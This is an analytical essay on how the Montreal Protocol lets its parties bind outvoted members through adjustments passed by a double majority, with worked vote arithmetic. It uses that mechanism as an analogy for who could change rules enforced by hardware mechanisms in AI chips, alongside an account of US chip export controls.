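# The Montreal Protocol's double-majority adjustments as a model for changing AI chip rules

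## The ozone treaty and the question of who may change AI chip rules

The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer is a 1987 treaty that limits, and in most cases ends, the production and use of chemicals that destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Every member of the United Nations belongs to it. Unusually, its members can tighten their existing obligations by a vote that binds even the states that voted no.

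That feature is relevant to AI chips. Engineers have proposed chips that would enforce rules on their own use, and if several states shared such rules, they would need a way to change them. No such arrangement exists, so the ozone treaty can serve here only as an analogy.

### The treaty and its two classes of members

In 1974, Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists in California, worked out how chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. The molecules last long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from ultraviolet light.

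Governments took a decade to respond. In 1985 twenty countries, including most of the large CFC producers, signed the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. The Convention commits its members to research and cooperation and leaves limits to later agreements, called protocols. Also in 1985, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported abnormally low ozone over Antarctica, and the talks sped up. Mostafa Tolba, then head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), steered governments towards the Montreal Protocol, which they signed in September 1987 and which came into force at the start of 1989. It now has 198 parties: all the UN's members, the European Union, the Cook Islands, Niue, the Holy See and Palestine.

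The Protocol lists the substances it controls in annexes. Annex A holds the main CFCs and the halons, which are gases for fighting fires. Annex B adds further CFCs and two solvents. Annex C covers mainly the HCFCs, which are less damaging to the ozone layer and which industry adopted as a stopgap. Annex E covers the pesticide methyl bromide, and Annex F covers the HFCs, which don't deplete ozone but do warm the climate. Each group has its own schedule, which lowers the limit in steps as a percentage of a baseline. The limits apply to a country's production and also to its "consumption", which the treaty defines as production plus imports minus exports, so even a country that makes no CFCs has a limit. For the ozone-depleting groups, the treaty weights each kilogram by how much ozone it destroys.

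The parties to the treaty meet once a year in the Meeting of the Parties. Panels of scientists and engineers report to the Meeting, which decides on exemptions, funding and cases of non-compliance. It can also adopt an adjustment, which changes the controls on substances the treaty already lists. An adjustment binds every party without ratification (a state's formal acceptance of a treaty or amendment).

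The Protocol divides its parties into two classes, partly by consumption per head. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country qualifies for later deadlines if its annual consumption of Annex A substances was below 0.3 kilograms per head on the day the Protocol entered into force for it, or at any time after that until 1 January 1999. Countries that qualify are called developing parties, or Article 5 parties, and all others are developed parties. Because the test uses past consumption, a country does not change class as it grows richer. About three quarters of the parties are developing parties, including China and India.

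The status gives developing parties more time to comply, originally ten years. The ten years run from the schedule that the parties agreed in London in 1990, so the developing parties kept their 2010 deadline for CFCs when the developed parties later brought their own forward to 1996. The parties wrote separate timetables for newer substances. Developing parties had to freeze their HCFC use in 2013, must hold it to 32.5 per cent of the baseline from 2025, and must end it in 2030 apart from a small allowance, mostly for servicing old equipment. For HFCs, developing parties have two timetables. The default begins with a freeze in 2024 and ends at 20 per cent of the baseline from 2045, while the other begins in 2028 and ends at 15 per cent from 2047.

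Article 5 also states that developing parties' capacity to comply will depend on the money and technology that the treaty promises them. A developing party that cannot comply because this help fell short may notify the treaty's secretariat. While the Meeting of the Parties considers the matter, nobody may start non-compliance proceedings against that party.

### Accelerators and the national rules on them

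An accelerator is a chip built for the large parallel calculations that train and run AI models. Most are graphics processors (GPUs) or descendants of them. The American companies Nvidia and AMD design many of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those. Huawei is the chief designer in China. Few other goods of comparable importance come from so few firms, so governments find accelerators convenient to control.

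The United States controls AI chips more than any other government does, through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. BIS has widened its restrictions on advanced chips unevenly since October 2022, chiefly to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power for frontier AI. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers with different access to chips. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

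A year after the Diffusion Rule, BIS loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters may apply to sell China chips up to the class of Nvidia's H200, and BIS judges each application on its merits, where it had previously presumed a refusal. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order, and its total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples of the chips before they leave. BIS kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. The trade-law note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) reports that, after exporters asked, BIS issued guidance saying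 these sales still need a license despite the shelving of the Diffusion Rule.

In November 2026 BIS tightened the rules again, extending them to rented chips. A Chinese company that cannot buy an accelerator may still be able to use one over the internet, and CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) described worries that data centres in Southeast Asia were offering such access. BIS (2026) presented the new rule as closing the gap between shipping a chip and giving remote access to it.

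*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the details. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The January rule's ceiling for a single chip is 21,000 units, so fewer than 600 chips near that ceiling would reach the threshold. A change of use after the chips are sold can also trigger the licence requirement, whoever owns them by then. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

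The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. It also added a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, on the ground that chips might be diverted from there to China. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt from this requirement.

The procedure matters as much as the content. BIS published the January rule without advance notice or public comment, as US export-control law allows, and it took effect the same day. The November rule also took effect on publication, with 60 days for comments afterwards. Malaysia and Brazil may comment like anybody else, but they have no vote. Most of the world's buyers can get the best accelerators only on the terms most recently set by one government department in another country.

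Congress may soon add to the chip rules. In early December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the annual defence bill, according to a Politico report relayed by Political Wire in *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott's was the last approval three of the bills needed to join the package, which Congress had yet to pass. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, which is one generation beyond the H200.

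Another of the three, the Chip Security Act, is about finding out where chips are. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls, which large-scale smuggling undermines. The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's (2026) *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism could be a signal from the chip that reveals roughly where it is, or simply a periodic visit by auditors. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal training, fairly objects that the wording "periodic" does not require surprise visits, so a smuggler could move the evidence in time.

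It is disputed whether the tougher option would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026, citing MIT Technology Review). Foster has nothing from them in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

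China can also apply pressure. In August 2023 it began to require export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chipmakers use. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and remote shut-off functions in the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained back doors. A year later China protested against a plan to put three export-control measures into the American defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The H20 episode matters more than this protest for any shared regime, because a control function that only Washington can operate looks to Beijing like a weapon inside the customer's own data centre.

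### Rules inside the chip

Export controls act on paperwork and shipments. Once a chip has shipped, the exporting state depends on inspectors, informers and the buyer's honesty. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a feature built into a chip that verifies or limits how the chip is used, which moves some of the enforcement into the chip itself. A location signal is a modest example.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a far more ambitious design, in which each accelerator is sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second, smaller processor. Everything that enters or leaves the accelerator passes through this second processor, which can therefore check what the accelerator is doing. If somebody tries to open the case, the device wipes its secret keys, and its makers could also set it to destroy the accelerator.

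The second processor can produce proofs, for example that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computation, without revealing how the company trained it. It can also enforce a ruleset, the set of rules that the mechanism applies to the chip. A ruleset might stop the chip from running outside an approved region, require a valid licence for any very large computation, or halt the training of a model that scores above a set level on a test of dangerous abilities.

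AI chip rules have to be replaceable because chips get faster, researchers learn which kinds of training are risky, and a limit that looked sensible one year may be pointless or harmful the next. The chip therefore needs a way to tell a legitimate replacement from a forgery, and the standard tool is the digital signature. The maker stores a public key on the chip. Whoever holds the matching private key can sign a file, and the chip checks the signature before it installs anything. Phones already check their system software this way. A chip can also require several signatures from different holders. A signed update is new firmware or a new set of rules that the chip accepts only with the required signatures.

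In Petrie and colleagues' proposal, the power to set and change the ruleset could lie with the chip's owner, with "a quorum of states", or with somebody in between. They also suggest requiring the device to install an update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and to block the accelerator if none arrives.

All of this is a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they list unsolved technical problems and expect early versions to compromise on security. Some components exist, such as the "confidential computing" in chips sold by Nvidia and others, which encrypts data while the chip works on it. No hardware-enabled mechanism under international control is in use, and the Chip Security Act would not create one, because only the US Commerce Department would have authority over its mechanisms.

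### Who could change shared rules

Suppose several dozen states agreed on a ruleset, and their accelerators enforced a ceiling on the size of training runs. Two years later, most of them want to lower the ceiling, and one refuses. If every member's signature is necessary, the old ceiling stays. If the change works like an ordinary treaty amendment, it binds only the states that ratify it, so the objector keeps the old ceiling. If the United States holds the only key, it can change the ceiling without asking anyone.

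The parties to the Montreal Protocol try to agree on adjustments by consensus. If that fails, they can vote, and an adjustment needs majorities among both the developing and the developed parties. It then binds even those that voted against it. A government that loses a vote on HCFCs still has to pass its own regulations and police its own factories, so it can delay. A rule for AI chips could be enforced by the hardware itself, because accelerators that need a new update every three months would apply the new rule or stop working. Who should be able to change rules that many states share, and should a change bind a state that voted against it?

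## Adjustment: a binding change without ratification

Article 2(9) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets the parties bind an outvoted member.

Article 2(9) allows two kinds of change. The parties may alter how much of a listed substance a country may produce or consume, and when the limits take effect. They may also alter a substance's ozone-depleting potential, the weight the treaty gives each kilogram of it. CFC-11, the reference gas, has a weight of 1. HCFC-22, for decades a standard gas in air conditioners, has a weight of 0.055, so a tonne of it counts as 55 kilograms of CFC-11.

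### From proposal to binding rule

Article 6 requires the parties to assess the controls at least every four years. They rely on three expert panels, which cover the science of the ozone layer, the environmental effects of ozone loss, and technology and economics. The parties must base any adjustment on these assessments, but Article 2(9) does not require the panels to recommend the change.

The next step is a written proposal, which the treaty's secretariat must send to every party at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. This gives governments time to consult their industries. In 2018, the year of the most recent adjustment, the United States submitted one proposal and Australia and Canada submitted another. Parties can still change the text after it is circulated. According to IISD's *30th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2018), a report from a research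 institute that follows environmental negotiations, Russia asked at the meeting for two more uses of HCFCs to be covered, and both were in the text that the parties adopted three days later.

At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus. Most of the bargaining happens in a contact group, a smaller negotiating session that reports back to the full meeting. The parties may vote only "as a last resort", and the proposal then needs two thirds of the votes cast and separate majorities of both the developing and the developed parties. Article 2(9) sets no limit on the days or rounds of negotiation, so the meeting must decide when efforts at consensus are exhausted.

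The decision then goes to the Protocol's depositary, the Secretary-General of the United Nations, who keeps the treaty's official text and must notify every party of the change without delay. The adjustment enters into force for all parties six months after the date of the notice, unless the decision sets another date. No government can opt out while it remains a party.

On the default timetable, the two six-month waiting periods mean that a proposal takes at least twelve months to become binding, even if the depositary sends the notice on the day of the decision. In practice the notice takes some weeks. The parties adopted the 2018 adjustment on 9 November, and the depositary's notice, the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018), is dated 21 December. The adjustment took effect six months later, on 21 June 2019. Counting the six months before the meeting, the procedure took at least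 thirteen months.

An adjustment can easily take twice as long. The parties meet once a year, so a proposal that misses the six-month deadline by a week has to wait for the following meeting and would become binding a little over two years after it went out.

An adjustment could also take effect sooner, at least on paper. The six months before the meeting are fixed, but the six months after the notice are only a default, and the wording does not stop the parties from choosing an earlier date. A year is quick for a treaty but much slower than a regulator such as BIS can act, since its 2026 chip rules took effect on publication.

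### The HCFC cap of 1995

A small change from the 1990s illustrates the procedure. The parties had brought HCFCs under control in 1992 through an amendment adopted in Copenhagen. From 1996, the amendment capped each developed party's yearly HCFC consumption at its 1989 HCFC consumption plus 3.1 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption. The CFC-based allowance left room for industry to switch from CFCs to HCFCs.

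At their meeting in Vienna in December 1995, the parties decided that the switch could be made under a lower cap. The adjustment to the cap is an instruction to replace the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight".

A hypothetical country consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs and 2,000 tonnes of HCFCs in 1989, both weighted by ozone-depleting potential. Under the old figure, it could consume 5,100 weighted tonnes of HCFCs a year (2,000 plus 3,100). Under the new one, it could consume 4,800. Because HCFC-22 has such a low weight, the difference of 300 weighted tonnes corresponds to roughly 5,500 tonnes of the actual gas.

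The parties adopted the change on 7 December 1995, the depositary sent the notice on 5 February 1996, and the new figure took effect for all parties on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995). The cap had started on 1 January, so the lower figure took effect midway through the cap's first year.

In the same package, the parties lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6. They gave this change its own effective date, 1 January 1997, presumably to avoid changing how methyl bromide was counted partway through a reporting year.

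Other parts of the package went much further than the HCFC figure. Until then the treaty had only frozen developed parties' use of methyl bromide at its 1991 level. The 1995 adjustment cut that level by a quarter starting in 2001 and by half starting in 2005, and banned use from 2010, apart from exemptions. It also gave developing parties their first HCFC timetable, with a freeze in 2016 and a phase-out in 2040. (Another adjustment, in 2007, brought those dates forward to 2013 and 2030.) So an adjustment can turn a freeze into a ban without giving states that ratified the freeze another chance to refuse.

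### Amendments, annex changes and ordinary decisions

An adjustment, like an amendment, can change the treaty's text as well as its numbers. The 1995 adjustment rewrote the whole article on methyl bromide and inserted new paragraphs into Article 5. Even IISD, whose reporters know the treaty well, called the 2018 adjustment "an amendment of Article 2F". Adjustments and amendments differ in what they may cover and whom they bind.

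| Type of change | What the parties can do with it | Whom it binds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjustment | Change amounts, timing or weights for substances already on the treaty's lists | Every party, without ratification | The lower HCFC cap of 1995 |
| Amendment | Change any part of the Protocol, including the lists of substances | Only the parties that ratify it | The Kigali Amendment of 2016 |
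| Annex change under the Vienna Convention | Add or alter an annex on scientific, technical or administrative matters | Every party that does not object within six months | The 1991 list of products containing CFCs or halons |
| Ordinary decision | Run the treaty: budgets, exemptions, requests to experts | All parties where the Protocol gives the Meeting of the Parties power to settle the matter; otherwise it only recommends | The methyl bromide exemptions of 2018 |

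The parties used both an adjustment and an amendment in 1997. They wanted to end the use of methyl bromide sooner and to have every country license its trade in ozone-depleting substances. Methyl bromide was already on the protocol's lists, so they could move the developed parties' deadline from 2010 to 2005 by adjustment. The adjustment took effect six months after the depositary's notice. Licensing was a new kind of obligation, so it needed an amendment. The amendment could not take effect before 1999 or without at least twenty ratifications, and it bound only the states that ratified it.

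A change to an annex falls between an adjustment and an amendment. Under Article 10 of the Vienna Convention, the Montreal Protocol's parent agreement, a new or altered annex binds every party except those that tell the depositary in writing within six months that they cannot accept it. The parties used this procedure in 1991 for a list of products, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans, that contained CFCs or halons. Parties that did not object had to stop importing those products from states outside the Protocol.

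Article 2(10) requires the parties to use the amendment procedure to add or remove a controlled substance, even though the lists of these substances are annexes and silence counts as consent to changes in other annexes. A government can therefore avoid controls on a new substance by never ratifying the amendment, but once it has accepted controls on a substance, it cannot refuse a stricter limit.

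Ordinary decisions are harder to classify because some have legal force and many do not. One of the 21 decisions the parties took at their 2018 meeting let named countries keep using set amounts of methyl bromide, including Argentina for strawberries and tomatoes and South Africa for mills and houses. It had legal effect because the Protocol's article on methyl bromide lets the parties permit critical uses. The definition of "production" gives them a similar power, since a country may subtract whatever it destroys with a technology the parties have approved. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the parties approved one such technology, steam plasma arc, in November 2026. This slightly changed what counts towards a country's limit. At the same meeting, they encouraged but did not require governments to share data on emissions of one HFC.

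A single decision can contain both binding and non-binding provisions. The first paragraph of the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2*, the 2018 decision on HCFCs, adopts the adjustment, which became binding. The next two paragraphs encourage the development of alternatives and urge countries to recover and recycle old gas, but require neither. The fourth asks the technology panel to report in 2023 and 2027 on how much HCFC is still available.

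### The Kigali Amendment

HFCs replaced CFCs and HCFCs in much of the world's cooling equipment, but the treaty did not list them until 2016. Until then, the parties could not restrict HFCs by adjustment, however large the majority.

Micronesia and Mauritius proposed bringing HFCs into the Protocol in 2009. Governments agreed to do so seven years later in Kigali, after an all-night session, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The amendment then needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, which it did on 1 January 2019. The Ozone Secretariat's *Ratification of the Kigali Amendment* (2017) explains that the amendment binds a state only once it enters into force for that state, which for latecomers is the ninetieth day after they ratify. The United States had pushed hard for the deal but did not ratify it until October 2022, after a Senate vote.

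allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026), citing the secretariat's count, reported that 176 of the 198 parties had ratified the Kigali Amendment by 18 November 2026. The 22 others include Iran, Iraq, Qatar, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Algeria. The gap is modest, since the ratifying states have well over nine tenths of the world's people, but it remains seventeen years after the first proposal. The 1995 HCFC figure, by contrast, applied to everyone within eight months of adoption.

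That comparison makes adjustments look a little better than they should. The parties spent much of the time before 2016 debating whether an ozone treaty should deal with a climate problem, who would pay, and how much time hot countries should get. An adjustment starts after the parties have settled questions of that size. The Kigali Amendment also puts some pressure on states that stay out, because from 2033 its members may not trade HFCs with them.

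Kigali also widened the adjustment procedure. The treaty measures HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, using each gas's global warming potential, which compares the heat it traps with the heat carbon dioxide traps. The amendment (*Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer*, Canada Treaty Series, 2019) added an item to Article 2(9) that lets the parties adjust these potentials, as they can ozone-depleting potentials. It also made HFCs controlled substances, which allows the parties to adjust their limits, and it expressly makes the developing parties' timetable subject to later adjustments. A developing country that ratified Kigali because of its 2045 or 2047 end point therefore also agreed that the other parties could change it.

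Parties don't have to ratify each adjustment to a control, but they must have ratified the control itself for an adjustment to affect them. Article 2(9) makes adjustments binding on all parties, yet an HFC adjustment would change nothing for Iran, which has not ratified the Kigali amendment and so has no HFC limit to lower. The same must have been true in 1996 of states that had not yet ratified the Copenhagen amendment and so had no HCFC cap, even though the depositary's notice put the new figure into force "for all Parties".

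For shared chip rules, this makes the contents of the founding agreement especially important. If that agreement capped the size of training runs and let members adjust the cap, a later vote could lower it for everyone. If members then wanted chips to report their location as well, and the founding agreement did not mention location, the ozone model would require an amendment, which any state could decline.

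### Whether an adjustment can loosen a limit

Most adjustments have tightened the rules, and most accounts describe the procedure as a way to do that. The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the first in 1990 and the latest in 2018. However, Article 2(9) does not explicitly restrict adjustments to lowering limits, and the 2018 adjustment did not lower any.

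The Protocol allows the parties to decide on "further adjustments and reductions of production or consumption", but it is unclear whether this lets them loosen a limit. Opponents of a looser limit could cite the words "further" and "reductions", and the preamble, which gives the elimination of ozone-depleting substances as the ultimate objective. Supporters could reply that "adjustments" must mean something more than "reductions", or the drafters would not have needed both words. The parties can also adjust ozone-depleting potentials, and scientific estimates of these may rise or fall.

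The parties' own drafting gives some support to the second lawyer's view that an adjustment need not reduce anything. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* collects the texts of 1995, 1997 and 1999. In 1997 the parties adopted "adjustments and reductions" for methyl bromide, because they were bringing its deadline forward. For CFCs and halons, where they were only giving developing parties a new baseline for production, they adopted "adjustments" alone. The 2018 text also omits "reductions". The omission may just be a drafting habit.

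The 2018 adjustment is the clearest case of loosening. The rules then in force required developed parties to end their production and consumption of HCFCs in 2020. Until 2030 they could still produce and consume up to 0.5 per cent of their baseline, but only to service refrigerators and air conditioners that existed in 2020. Many older fire-extinguishing systems also use HCFCs, and the technology panel had reported that developed parties would still need them for these systems and for a few niche uses.

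The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed by the Thirtieth Meeting of the Parties* adds three permitted uses: servicing fire equipment that existed in 2020, solvents for making rocket engines, and medical sprays for treating burns. It leaves the allowance at 0.5 per cent. It adds the same three uses for developing parties, whose larger allowance begins in 2030 and averages 2.5 per cent a year over ten years.

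The adjustment also added a sentence that could have a greater effect. HCFC production and consumption must now end except where the parties decide to permit an amount for "uses agreed by them to be essential". This exemption has no percentage ceiling, and the parties can grant future exemptions by ordinary decision, without the six months' notice that an adjustment requires. At the same meeting, they decided to include HCFCs in an existing exemption for laboratory work.

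Delegates understood that they were relaxing a rule. According to IISD, Nigeria warned that the new exemptions might "open a floodgate" of requests from other parties, and Switzerland doubted that an allowance for servicing was the right approach. Several developing parties also wanted countries with very hot climates to be able to use HCFCs in cooling equipment beyond 2025, but others objected that this would be a "blank check". The parties agreed only to look into flexibility later. IISD's account mentions nobody who argued that Article 2(9) forbids loosening. This is weak evidence that governments didn't take the objection seriously, since someone would probably have raised it if they had.

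The idea predates 2018. In 2007, the parties accepted earlier HCFC deadlines on the understanding that they would return to the difficult cases, and they promised to consider essential uses by 2015 for developed parties and by 2020 for developing ones.

The 1997 adjustment tightened some rules and loosened others. It moved the methyl bromide phase-out forward by five years for developed parties, but also widened the exemption from "critical agricultural uses" to "critical uses". South Africa's 2018 exemption for use in houses would have been hard to justify under the old wording. The adjustment also changed the CFC and halon production baseline for developing parties, from past consumption to past production, up to a per-person ceiling. This allowed more production in countries that made more CFCs than they used, and less in countries that made fewer.

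Lowering the weight for methyl bromide in 1995 did not change the amount a country could use, even though each tonne now counted for less. Suppose a country used 1,000 tonnes in 1991, and the limit is 75 per cent of that. With a weight of 0.7, the baseline is 700 and the limit is 525, or 750 tonnes of gas. With a weight of 0.6, the baseline is 600 and the limit is 450, still 750 tonnes. The weight cancels out because methyl bromide is alone in its annex. A new weight could matter for HFCs because they share one limit. If the parties lowered the global warming potential assigned to one gas, countries that had moved towards that gas since their baseline years could use more HFCs within their limits.

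None of the adjustments of 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2018 raised a percentage limit or postponed a phase-out date. When the parties loosened controls, they widened the permitted uses or created exemptions. It is an open question whether they could postpone a phase-out date by adjustment. Article 2(9) lets them change the "timing" of controls without specifying earlier or later, so a government that opposed a delay would have to base its legal case mainly on the word "reductions" and the aim stated in the preamble.

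## Double majority: how the votes are counted

Since the London Amendment of 1990, the treaty has required two thirds of the votes, including separate majorities of developing and developed parties. The original rule protected the countries that used the most CFCs and halons.

### The 1987 rule

Under the original Article 2(9), an adjustment needed the support of two thirds of the parties voting, and those supporters had to represent at least 50 per cent of the total consumption of controlled substances. Each party therefore counted equally toward the two-thirds requirement, but counted toward the 50 per cent requirement in proportion to its consumption.

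Counting consumption as well as parties gave large consumers a veto if they acted together. In the late 1980s the United States and the twelve countries of the European Community each used roughly 30 per cent of the parties' CFCs. Together they had 13 votes, far short of the third needed to defeat a proposal on the count of parties. But a change supported by all the other parties would have represented only about 40 per cent of consumption, and would have failed.

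Developing parties had almost no weight in the count of consumption, because their consumption was low, which was also what qualified them for later deadlines. The rule measured the 50 per cent against the consumption of all parties, including those that did not vote, so a large consumer that abstained or did not attend had the same effect on this count as one that voted no.

One provision had a higher threshold. The 1987 treaty required developed parties to halve their CFC use from 1998 unless the parties decided otherwise. That decision needed two thirds of the votes and two thirds of consumption, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. This made the cut hard to cancel, since countries with slightly more than a third of consumption could keep it in place.

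It also made the cut hard to strengthen. UNEP's *Report Of The First Session Of The Third Meeting*, which covers talks held in March 1990, records how the lawyers preparing the London meeting applied the two tests. On their reading, new interim cuts in CFCs needed the support of countries with two thirds of consumption, because the cuts would replace the 1998 provision. A complete end to CFCs in 2000 needed countries with only half, which made it easier to adopt than the interim cuts. Every new limit on halons also needed only half.

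### The change in London

The first proposal to change the voting rule dates from November 1989, when a group of lawyers collected the parties' suggestions for the London meeting. One suggestion was to keep the consumption test and also require the support of two thirds of the developing parties voting. According to UNEP's *Report of the Legal Drafting Group* (1989), its proponents, whom the report does not name, wanted a "more balanced" way of taking decisions. They were very probably developing countries, since the addition would have helped nobody else.

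The lawyers pointed out that another requirement would make decisions harder to adopt. They suggested that the parties could get the balance they wanted by ending the sentence after "present and voting", which would delete the consumption test and leave only a two-thirds vote. By March 1990 the draft amendment contained both versions as alternatives.

The parties adopted neither. The final text, in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, deletes the consumption test, as the lawyers had suggested, but replaces it with separate majorities of the developed and developing parties. This gave developing parties their own check on changes. The original proposal had set their threshold at two thirds, which would have let slightly more than a third of them block a change, but the final text requires only a majority. The big consumers lost the weight their consumption had given them. They kept some protection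 as members of the developed class, but Liechtenstein's vote in that class counts as much as that of the United States.

The treaty's membership helps explain why the developed parties agreed. At the London meeting, UNEP's head, Tolba, said that the 60 parties accounted for over 90 per cent of the production and consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals. He added that a hundred UN members had not joined, and that two of them contained over a third of humanity. He meant China and India, which attended as observers and whose use of refrigerators was about to grow. Under the 1987 rule, a country that joined would have let the existing large consumers decide how much it could consume later.

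After the parties adopted the amendment, India's representative said that the original treaty had discriminated against developing countries, that the new text met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend it to her government. China's representative said much the same. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) records both statements but no mention of the voting rule by either representative. Most of the argument in London was about money and technology, and the fund that the parties created there probably did more than the voting rule to persuade the two countries to join.

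The new voting rule was part of the same bargain. Gallagher (1992), who was in London as legal adviser to Australia's youth delegation, describes it in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* as a sign of the treaty's new concern for developing states that used little of the controlled substances. She explains that the parties adopted the same double majority for decisions about the fund and about developing parties that could not meet their obligations. As a group, the countries that depended on the fund therefore had a say in both the limits and the help.

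The parties removed the two-thirds consumption test by adjustment, when they replaced the whole paragraph that contained it. They removed the 50 per cent consumption test through the London Amendment, which took effect in August 1992 and only for the states that had ratified it. For some years, the parties that had not ratified it were therefore still formally under the 1987 voting rule. A contested vote in the 1990s could have begun with an argument about which rule to use, but the parties never held one.

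### The arithmetic

Suppose 150 developing and 50 developed parties vote for or against a proposal. Two thirds of 200 is 133⅓, so the proposal needs at least 134 votes in favour, including at least 76 from developing parties and 26 from developed parties.

The developing parties could supply the required 134 votes on their own, but a proposal also needs a majority of the developed parties. If 25 developed parties vote no, the proposal fails, even if the other 175 parties all support it.

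The developing majority has no comparable effect, because with these numbers any proposal that wins two thirds of all votes also wins a majority of developing parties. Of any 134 votes in favour, at most 50 can come from developed parties, so at least 84 must come from developing ones, which is more than the 76 needed.

To find where this begins to be true, let D be the number of developing parties that vote and N the number of developed parties that vote. A proposal lacks a developing majority if at least half of the developing parties, D/2, vote no. It can still have two thirds overall only if no more than a third of all voters, (D + N)/3, vote no. Both can happen together only if

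D/2 ≤ (D + N)/3

Multiplying both sides by six gives 3D ≤ 2D + 2N, which simplifies to D ≤ 2N. Once developing voters outnumber developed voters by more than two to one, the two-thirds requirement already guarantees a majority of developing voters.

The requirement for a majority of developing parties still matters when developing voters outnumber developed ones by exactly two to one. With 100 developing and 50 developed voters, a proposal could win all 50 developed votes and 50 developing ones. That makes 100 out of 150, exactly two thirds, but the proposal fails because the developing parties have split evenly. Votes come in whole numbers, so the boundary can shift by one voter. By the same algebra, requiring a developed majority would add nothing if developed voters outnumbered developing ones by more than two to one.

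In the room of 200, the developing parties can use the two-thirds requirement to block a proposal. Any 67 votes against it leave at most 133 in favour, one too few. Sixty-seven is about 45 per cent of the developing parties and fewer than the 75 votes they would need to deny the proposal a majority in their own class, so the two-thirds requirement protects them better than the class majority adopted in London. The developed parties have only 50 votes and cannot reach 67 without help, so only they need a class majority for protection.

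A proposal can also win a majority in both classes and still fall short of two-thirds overall. Seventy-six developing-country votes and 26 developed-country votes would satisfy both classes, but they total only 102, barely half of the parties voting. A proposal with the minimum of 26 developed-country votes needs 108 developing-country votes to reach two-thirds.

### The count in 1990 and today

In 1990 the developing majority did matter. UNEP's report of the London meeting lists the 54 parties that attended but does not show which had Article 5 status. Twenty-four were developing countries, if we include Malta, Singapore and South Africa, whose status is debatable. The other 30 were 29 developed states and the European Economic Community, which had no vote beyond those of its members, so there were 53 votes in all.

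If the new rule had applied to that meeting, a proposal would have needed 36 votes. The 29 developed parties could have reached that total with seven developing votes, but the requirement for a majority of the 24 developing parties would have blocked the proposal, because seven is six short of 13. The requirement for a majority of developed parties would have had some effect too. All 24 developing parties could have reached 36 with 12 developed votes, three short of a developed majority.

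Today's 198 parties consist of about 148 developing parties, 49 developed states and the EU. The table compares the three cases, assuming every party votes.

| | Round numbers | London, 1990 | Today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing voters | 150 | 24 | 148 |
| Developed voters | 50 | 29 | 49 |
| Votes needed overall | 134 | 36 | 132 |
| Fewest developing votes within that total | 84 | 7 | 83 |
| Developing majority | 76 | 13 | 75 |
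| Fewest developed votes within that total | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Developed majority | 26 | 15 | 25 |

The difference arose because more countries joined the treaty. Besides the 54 parties, 42 states that had not joined sent delegations to London, and nearly all of these were developing countries. If all 42 had joined the next day, developing countries would have outnumbered developed ones by close to two to one. The ratio is now about three to one. The parties wrote the rule mainly to benefit developing countries, but when everyone votes, it now protects developed ones.

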